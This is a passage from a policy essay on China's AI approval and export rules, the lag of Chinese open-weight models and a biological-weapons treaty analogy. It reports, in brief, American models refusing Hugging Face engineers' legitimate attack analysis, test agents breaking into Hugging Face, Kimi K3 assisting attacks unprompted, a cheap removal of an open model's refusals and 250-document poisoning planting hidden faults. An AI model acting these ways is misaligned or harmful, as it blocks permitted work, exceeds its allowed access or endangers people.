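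The standard warns providers about malware, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no tests for them. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps the same approach.

China's incident rules have a similar focus. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* summarises guidance under which a provider must immediately report serious breaches of socialist values or large data leaks if they happen five times in 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, covers only imminent catastrophic risks.

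### Waiting times and numbers

Filings in Beijing took four months on average until the city began guiding applicants individually, which cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By February 2026, companies there had filed 216 models, more than a quarter of the national total. Average filing times in other provinces may differ.

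ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el* (2026) gives the latest official count, for the end of October 2026. The table lists it with earlier totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Mondaq guide.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
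| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Officials approved about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. These figures count services, and one company or model can account for several. The CAC doesn't publish how many applications it refuses, or how many companies give up or never apply, so a rising total can't show how much the rule deters companies.

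Many products also launched without waiting for approval. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against AI products that broke its rules, and missing filings were among the first targets. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, about ten times as many as had completed either procedure by the end of that month. Some of the 14,000 had broken other rules, but the total is large enough that small developers probably often launched first and hoped nobody would notice.

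### What a developer can do without filing

The next table shows where the filing rule applies. The last column concerns an October 2026 export-control draft, which covers only the most advanced models.

| Activity | Filing with the CAC | Export licence under the October draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and testing a model | No | No |
| Tools for a company's own staff in China | No | No |
| A chatbot for the Chinese public | Yes | No |
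| A Chinese public app that uses a filed model | Registration only | No |
| Online access for users abroad | No | No |
| Publishing a model's weights | No | Yes, though it may be automatic |
| Installing a model on servers abroad | No | Yes, though it may be automatic on the provider's own cloud |

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing finished a model on 1 March 2026. Its engineers could use the model that day to help build the next one. The laboratory could sell access in Singapore, and a Chinese bank could install the model for its own staff, subject to the usual laws on personal data. Only a chatbot for the Chinese public would have to wait for approval, which would come around the start of May if it took Beijing's average time.

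The laboratory could also publish the weights in March, because the CAC's rule covers the service, not the weights. Whoever runs the model for the public has to file. According to the Mondaq guide, a company that hosts an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to Chinese users under its own name generally needs its own filing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that weights also did not need an export licence to leave the country.

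This changed on 16 October, when the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the part on frontier models. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of three conditions:

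- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use the figure of 10²⁶. ChinaTalk reports that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the largest Chinese training runs have reached about a fifth of it. If that is right, those American rules would not yet cover any Chinese model on the market. Four recent Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, do exceed two trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion.

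The licence is still a proposal. Comments closed on 15 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that this registration isn't an export licence and lists licensing weights to foreign users among the cases that require it. The announcement isn't explicit about whether publishing weights for free counts. DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered, evidently assuming that it did. Within a week, a state-media account reported that they had completed the steps for open-sourcing and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval. MiniMax said it had registered some models that it had not yet released,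 according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

In answers reprinted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, so exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. Technology that is already public would need no licence. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final. Chinese companies will lose days at most if the licences stay automatic, but if officials start refusing them, China will have an approval rule for open frontier releases, which the White House's August framework deliberately avoided.

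### Why Chinese developers have stayed close

Chinese models trail American ones by months. The performance gap that Abiri cites narrowed sharply between January 2024 and February 2025, when the filing rule was already in force, so the rule didn't prevent Chinese companies from gaining ground. It may still have slowed them, but nobody can observe how they would have done without it.

The simplest explanation is that the rule only delays a product launch in one country. During a two-month wait, the developer loses time with customers but can continue its research, as with the release reviews in the example of firms A, B and C. The tests also require relatively easy changes, since a developer can put a filter in front of a finished model to block forbidden subjects. An American test for cyberattack skills, however, might find a danger that the developer couldn't remove without making the model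 worse at ordinary programming. Quick Chinese approvals are therefore a poor guide to how long a test for catastrophic risk would take, though they are a better guide to what happens when a government reviews releases on a short schedule and lets engineers keep working.

China's government also wants its AI companies to succeed. Beijing's guidance for applicants, the speed of the October registrations and the softening of the 2023 draft all fit this aim. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China used enforcement against internet platforms to push big technology companies towards fields such as AI. But the campaign against 14,000 products shows that officials aren't lenient with everyone. They may be easier on leading laboratories than on small apps, but the published figures don't identify the companies, so they can't show whether this is true.

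The protected home market matters more for sales. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a Chinese developer that waits two months for its filing doesn't lose sales to them in that time. The rule adds to this protection, because a start-up that builds on a filed Chinese model needs only the local registration, while one that runs an unfiled American open model on its own servers needs the full filing.

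Foreign companies can get approval, usually with Chinese help. In July 2026, seven AI services that run on phones completed their filings, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*. Apple's relies partly on Alibaba's Qwen models. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) gives 8 July 2026 as the completion date of Apple's filing, and a filing number containing the digits 20250616. If those digits are the date the application began, Apple waited almost 13 months. Apple itself may have caused some of that delay, and trade disputes may have contributed. Still, 天极网 judged that Apple had fallen behind on AI in China before its service started.

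The same rule would have a different effect in a country without barriers to foreign models. Chinese developers have to wait for approval only at home, where they face hardly any foreign rivals, and can release models without that wait abroad, where they face many. American developers earn most of their money in markets open to foreign models, so an American rule that copied China's filing system would leave them with more competitors not bound by the rule than Chinese developers face.

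Chinese progress also draws on American work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese laboratories had kept close behind American ones, probably through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns. In Gan's central example, copying supplied 80 percent of the follower's progress. Such a follower would lose little from domestic paperwork as long as the leader kept advancing. A delay to the leader's own research would set it back more, because it has nobody to copy from.

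Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers publish innovations of their own. He attributes the remaining lag mainly to computing power. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. With a spending gap that large, the effect of two months of paperwork would be hard to detect even if it did slow Chinese research.

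### Two readings of the Chinese system

Some people conclude from this that approval and competitiveness can coexist. That fits Abiri's claim that well-designed rules burden companies little and sometimes help them by reducing uncertainty. The studies he cites for this mostly concern environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. China adds a case from AI, where hundreds of companies have passed through an approval rule while the country's best laboratories narrowed the gap with the leaders. But the case supports the claim only for rules like China's, which apply at launch and do not restrict development. It provides little evidence about the power to block training that Amodei requested in November.

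Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, draws the opposite lesson. Writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, he describes an algorithm registry that began as a light requirement after launch. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model was safe and ideologically acceptable, so registration in effect became licensing. He expects an American review to change in the same way, because a government that can block a company's revenue can ask for safeguards against cyberweapons today and for friendlier answers about federal policy later.

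Loesel also says that light rules can become a bottleneck for AI development, but he gives no evidence that China's did. His strongest argument is about power, and Chinese developers' success doesn't answer it, because a country can have competitive AI companies whose products avoid whatever the government dislikes. So someone can accept the evidence on speed and still reject the system.

The rules that China added in 2026 bear out part of his prediction about drift:

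- In April, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots. They require security controls over a service's whole life and forbid providers to give users' conversations to third parties, as GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports. They took effect in July.
- The CAC published draft rules on digital humans, meaning computer-generated presenters and characters, according to 黃, in *《駐京專電》網信辦：就《數字虛擬人信息服務管理辦法》公開徵求意見*.
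- China's planning ministry called for faster work on a general AI law, according to the July issue of 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

The approval rules have covered more each year, and the October draft would extend them from services to the models themselves. Over the same period, however, Beijing halved its average waiting time for approval. Most of the additions concern what users see, and none requires developers to get permission before training a model.

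The courts would partly determine how far an American system drifts. A Chinese company has little chance of overturning a decision by the CAC, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a company challenge a final order in court. That protection is weaker when officials use informal pressure, as Jessica Ji said they already do under the White House's voluntary scheme.

Loesel would prefer that companies voluntarily submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few weeks before release, with officials having no veto. Less than a month later, Trump signed an order that took roughly that form. Such a scheme puts a handicap on the companies that volunteer, which Chinese developers avoid because they all have to file.

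## Chinese open-weight models on the American market

A Chinese developer can reach American users by registering the export and publishing the weights. It needs no filing number from China's Cyberspace Administration and no approval from any American official. An American company can download the weights the same day and run them on American servers without paying or contacting the developer. An American approval rule would be harder to enforce against this developer than against any other company.

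### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months. Scores for single models are much less certain than these averages suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later.

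The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers only cyber tasks. It found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The longest estimate of the lag comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. On 1 May, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results.

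CAISI assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the model's chance of solving the task as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model therefore solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the scores, weighting each field equally, and puts them on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

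Much of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 at 96 percent on one mathematics contest and came within six points of it on a well-known set of science questions. On a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a test on which every strong model scores above 90 percent can't separate them. *How far behind are open models* compares a public and a private set of benchmarks and finds that the public set understates the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index relies heavily on public tests, that could explain most of the difference between its four-month estimate and CAISI's eight.

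The gap can also look larger than it is because people often test open models through hosting companies, which may run degraded versions. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of the developer's published scores.

The estimates also compare different things. Epoch compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing in April, also compared Chinese and American models and gave seven months as the usual view. The two comparisons are similar only because the best open models are mostly Chinese. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the narrowest definition. For each open model, it finds the first closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. GLM-5.2 reached 51 points in June, 3.4 months after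 GPT-5.4 did. But the best closed model already had 60 points, and the 3.4 months don't show how long Zhipu would need to reach that score.

| Estimate | What it compares | Tasks | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, averaged since January | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
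| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model to equal it | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and earlier closed models | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

These lags depend on release dates, so an approval rule would change them. If a 90-day review delayed American models but not Chinese ones, the eight-month lag CAISI reported would shrink to about five months even if Chinese laboratories made no extra progress. The shorter lag would therefore not prove that the rule had let China catch up in developing models.

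### Who uses them

The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) investigated American use of Chinese models for seven months and published their report on 20 November. Both chairmen are Republicans who want restrictions, and they picked three companies as illustrations, so the report can't show how typical the three are. The companies' own answers supply much of the detail, which makes that part more reliable than the warnings around it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) sets out the three cases:

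- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.
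- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. It told the committees that replacing one of them, which sits inside a larger system, could take six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese open-weight models, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

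Downloads are one proxy for use. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 percent of downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A single download may be for a student's experiment or a bank's whole call centre, so the percentages measure interest better than use.

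The other substitute measure is traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. According to The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI’s Affordability*, nearly half of the text that American companies processed there in July went through Chinese models, up from about 11 percent at the start of the year. This figure can overstate the Chinese share of the market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It can also understate that share, because the data exclude companies that run Qwen on their own machines.

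The share is also measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process) rather than money. The Daily Upside cites a note by the bank Citi that says Chinese companies charge as little as $0.18 per million tokens, while American companies charge $4 on average. At those prices, Chinese models with half of the tokens would earn about 4 percent of the spending. Citi compares the lowest Chinese price with the average American price, so the true share is probably higher, but American companies still take most of the revenue.

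### What they cost

Playtech's *Modelele AI din China cuceresc companiile americane* gives OpenRouter's list prices for a million output tokens as $30 on GPT-5.5, $3 on GLM-5.2 and $0.18 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. These prices don't account for how many tokens each model needs for a job. Exame's *Empresas trocam ChatGPT e Claude por modelos chineses de IA* (2026) reports a calculation by Artificial Analysis that does, in which the same workload cost $4,811 on Claude and $544 on GLM.

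The price difference nearly disappears between models of equal ability. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability and price per token. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. So companies that switch from the best American model to a Chinese one save mainly because they stop paying for ability they don't need. They could save almost as much with a small American model, but they couldn't download and adapt it.

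Published weights also lead hosting companies to compete, because any company with servers can offer the model. The Manhattan Institute argues that this competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, so customers pay nothing towards the research. The House committees say that state funds and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

Complying with an approval rule would add little to the price gap between American and Chinese models. If OpenAI raised its prices by 2 percent, the top of Scott Alexander's estimate for testing rules, a million tokens of GPT-5.5 output would cost $30.60 instead of $30, while GLM-5.2 would still cost $3. American developers became expensive relative to Chinese ones and lost their lead in downloads without any approval rule. Waiting for approval could still hurt them, but the price gap is not evidence that it would.

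### Outside the rule and beyond recall

An American official trying to control a Chinese open-weight model faces two problems: the rule does not bind the developer, and no one can control the copies of the model. The second problem is the same for an open-weight model from California or Paris, but people often confuse the two because the leading open models are Chinese.

| | Offered as a service | Published weights |
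| --- | --- | --- |
| American developer | Officials can delay the launch and later order changes or a shutdown | Officials can delay publication, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Chinese developer | A rule on American sales can require approval or block the service | The developer can publish without approval, and nobody can recall the copies |

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June worked because Anthropic ran them itself. If it had published the weights of Fable 5, the Commerce Department could have ordered it to delete the file from its website, but everyone who already had a copy could have kept using it. The same applies to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, and to Google's Gemma 4. The European Commission could order the French company Mistral to withdraw an open model from the market, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

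Safeguards don't hold up well once a model's weights are published. According to the House report, researchers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's newest open model refused from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that other people have made from Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba corrected a dangerous flaw in Qwen, most of those models would keep the flaw until their makers noticed.

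Approval before publication matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because no one can block an open model once it is published. The White House's August framework, however, reviews only closed models.

The usual thresholds of computing power are a poor fit for the developer's side of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of its more speculative figure for GPT-5, yet the two models score within two points of each other on Epoch's index. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ and even the European threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for gpt-oss-120b is lower still, so a rule with these thresholds would leave out the American open model along with the Chinese one. Neither model would be at a disadvantage to the other, but the rule would provide no protection from either.

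Users see it as an advantage that open weights cannot be recalled. In July, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the work required submitting real attack code. Uren (2026) describes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* how the engineers instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, so no sensitive data left the company. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

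The June suspension also gave foreign customers a reason to want a model that no government can take away. Newspim, a South Korean news outlet, summarises a Financial Times report in which Tom Sheridan of the investment firm RTP Global says he advises European start-ups that a self-hosted Chinese model is a safer choice than an American one. Binding every developer wouldn't remove this handicap. If an approval rule let officials withdraw any American model at short notice, it would make all American developers less attractive to a customer in Berlin than a downloaded model that Washington can't switch off. A rule that only let officials decide before release would do less of this damage.

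### Learning from the leader

Distillation is one reason Chinese models stay close to American ones. A developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) a very large number of questions, records its answers, and trains its own model (the student) to give similar ones. This lets the developer skip much of the trial and error that went into the teacher. War on the Rocks calls distillation a standard method that every AI laboratory uses, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for its open model Olmo 3. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. In September, three American security agencies said that six leading Chinese developers had done this on an industrial scale. The House committees describe proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

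Observers disagree about how much distillation explains the performance of Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation can't explain away Kimi K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI loses when people think Chinese companies can match it by themselves. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* takes a middle position, arguing that Chinese laboratories have strong researchers and models of their own, and that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch from a good model to a nearly leading one. Each advance at the Western frontier then gives them a new model to distill.

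If that is right, slowing the leader slows the follower too, as in Gan's catch-up formula. The same effect applies to a release review, though calculations of head starts usually leave it out. Chinese developers can't query a model that nobody outside the company can use. Suppose a review delays an American model by 90 days. A follower that depends entirely on copying its answers would also start 90 days later, and the American developer's head start with customers would stay the same length. A follower that does all its own research would not be delayed, and the head start would shrink by the full 90 days. The actual loss is somewhere between zero and 90 days, and it's smaller if the reviewers and early partners keep their access secure.

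Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Uren cites, thinks people overstate the effect of distillation and that newer training methods are making it less important. A Chinese laboratory that no longer needed to distil American models would keep developing its own as quickly while American companies waited for approval. American companies can try to block distillation, but according to Just Security their technical defences have not been enough. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

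### When a few months matter

The lag matters little for most sales. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang says the company gives "lower-level tasks" to Kimi K2.6 and the hardest ones to Anthropic's Fable. He says this combination performs better and costs less than the company's earlier all-American setup. The start-up Lindy moved all of its agents' traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek V4 and says it saves millions of dollars. A 90-day delay to the next Fable would not affect Lindy's choice, and DoorDash would use the old Fable for three more months.

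The delay would cost American developers more where customers pay for the very best model. How long a developer has that market to itself depends on which estimate of the Chinese lag is right. If Chinese models trail by four months and keep their pace, a 30-day review leaves three months and a 90-day review leaves one. If they trail by eight months, the same reviews leave seven months and five. Investors take the shorter figures seriously. After Moonshot and Alibaba announced new models within days of each other in July, estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined value fell by $314 billion, according to an analyst quoted in The Daily Upside.

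The lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download and misuse a comparable model. According to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April. The committees conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month gap no longer holds for cybersecurity. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also rated Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open model so far.

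The gap may remain wider on the hardest tasks. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on real flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting. Less advanced models can also do harm. According to the House committees, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

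An American approval rule can only delay this kind of misuse until a developer not bound by the rule publishes an equivalent model. By the AI Security Institute's figures, that gives defenders four to seven months. An immediate release would give them less time and would let other developers distill the model sooner. The case for review depends on whether defenders use the delay, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's warning that they have less time than before.

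A strategic lead is harder to judge from published models. CAISI compared only publicly available models, which left out any that American companies had withheld or were still testing. Chinese companies might hold models back too, though until now they have released most of their best work within weeks. Anysphere built on Kimi, and the Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 also started from Chinese models. American companies can therefore learn from Chinese models even while they lead, but they would lose that benefit if Beijing began to refuse export licences.

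Chan told Congress that if AI came down to computing power, the United States would have the decisive advantage. A short review of finished models does not reduce that advantage, and limits on chip sales can help preserve it.

The House committees worry about a different strategic loss, dependence on Chinese models. They compare these models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer raises prices or Beijing cuts off exports, though the user loses the next version. DoorDash's answer also suggests that most uses are easy to replace. The argument is stronger for models that are deeply embedded or whose origin the user doesn't know.

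### Bans, hosting conditions and scheduled releases

The committees make 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work (with narrow waivers) and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for tracing where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. Yeni Şafak notes that none of the recommendations is law yet, and that the investigation did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or a data leak because of the models.

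A ban in government systems is the easiest of these to enforce, because the government is the customer. It would shield American developers from Chinese competition in federal work, but Airbnb and DoorDash could keep using Chinese models. Enforcement would also depend on knowing which models a product uses, and Anysphere's customers didn't know that Composer 2 came from Kimi until someone outside the company noticed. A bill of materials would help with honest suppliers, but a supplier that renamed a model and lied about it would be much harder to catch.

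A general ban would go further. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Several signatories make money when others run open models, but they are right that a ban would deprive American users of useful tools, as Hugging Face's experience in July showed. Uren opposes an outright ban for the same reason. A ban would also leave American developers competing with the same Chinese models in every other country.

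The administration has considered conditions on hosting instead. Axios reports on a possible executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. This approach has an advantage over a rule on developers because American cloud companies have to obey American law, while Chinese laboratories do not. If the government required a safety review of every powerful model that an American company hosts, Chinese and American open models would face the same wait on the hosted market, which accounts for an important share of the American use of Chinese models.

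The condition officials discussed is different, because it singles out Chinese models and requires a guarantee that no host can honestly give. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the British institute showing that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden fault in a model. It says that checking a finished model for such faults is difficult, perhaps impossible, but acknowledges that nobody has publicly shown a Chinese state backdoor in one. A careful host would probably stop offering Chinese models, but its customers could still rent bare servers and install the model files themselves.

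The Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, has an even weaker effect on models that are already public. Zhipu has been on the list while Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 and OpenRouter sold access to it. Albergotti (2026) objects in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that none of the government's options addresses what American laboratories consider the real problem, the use of their models' output as training data.

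The Manhattan Institute would rather compete with Chinese models, and proposes that Congress protect American laboratories from antitrust claims when they cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. Laboratories that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because they can't plan around American open releases, which come without warning. Licences also matter. Of the larger Chinese releases, 81 percent carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones. American models may already be more secure. CAISI found in 2025 that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model it tested.

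The proposal needs models that are strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' own business. The institute admits that this range is narrow. If Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by four months, an American laboratory has to publish a model less than four months after launching it as a paid service, or the Chinese alternative will be better. If a 90-day review delays the launch and Chinese developers keep their speed, the laboratory has about one month of exclusive sales. If the lag is eight months, as CAISI estimates, it has eight months of exclusive sales without the review and five with it. Laboratories therefore have an obvious reason to refuse the bargain if the lag is four months and some reason to accept it if the lag is eight.

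The risk evaluation would make the bargain an approval rule for the laboratories that accept it, since they couldn't release a model that failed. But the schedule would put pressure on the evaluators to pass a model by a certain date, and Chinese developers would face neither the schedule nor the evaluation. Once an American model's weights were published, its maker also couldn't stop others from training their own models on its answers, because anyone could question it without limit on their own machines. If the evaluators missed a risk, the developer couldn't recall the model, just as Zhipu and Alibaba can't recall theirs.

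## State programmes that are exempt or secret

Zhipu and Alibaba escape an American approval rule because they are foreign. A government can also escape a rule it wrote or signed, either by exempting its own programmes or by cheating. The best-documented case of cheating is the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans developing or keeping biological weapons.

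### A treaty without inspections

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up these weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the Americans. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two powers removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

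At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the documents are still secret. Most of what historians know comes from scientists who worked in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities and also involved the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

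Western governments had suspicions long before they had proof. In 1979, a leak from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials questioned the Soviet account the next year, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The proof came from a person inside the programme:

1. In late October 1989, the director of a major Soviet research institute defected to Britain.
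2. In March 1990, the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme.
3. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 more times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.
4. In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty.
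5. In September 1992, Russia promised the Americans and British access to its military laboratories. Talks on how to arrange the visits broke down by 1996.

The US State Department found in April 2021 that Russia "maintains an offensive [biological weapons] program" (quoted in NDU Press, 2023). Its 2025 compliance report found that this programme had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one (The Washington Times, 2025). Russia denies any illegal development or production (NTI, *Russia Biological Overview*). Leitenberg and Zilinskas are more cautious than the State Department in their joint book. They call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because no outsider knows what has happened in three military laboratories since 1992 (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

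### Did the breach harm the countries that complied?

There is a good case that the United States lost little by giving up its biological weapons. It kept its nuclear weapons, so a Soviet biological attack would have risked a nuclear reply. Nixon reportedly gave his speechwriter William Safire this reason for doing without biological weapons. Leitenberg adds that the delivery systems the Soviet military had produced could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He found no evidence for reports of biological weapons carried by long-range missiles. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the West, and it is hard to name a crisis in which keeping its own would have helped the United States.

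The same facts look worse from Europe and China, which were within range. Deterrence also depends on the victim knowing who attacked, and people can mistake a deliberate outbreak of disease for a natural one. Nor does deterrence prevent accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk. When the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists with dangerous knowledge needed new work. Leitenberg reports that virtually no weapons expertise or material spread to other countries, and American and European money helped convert the civilian sites to legitimate research, though nobody could have counted on that outcome in 1972.

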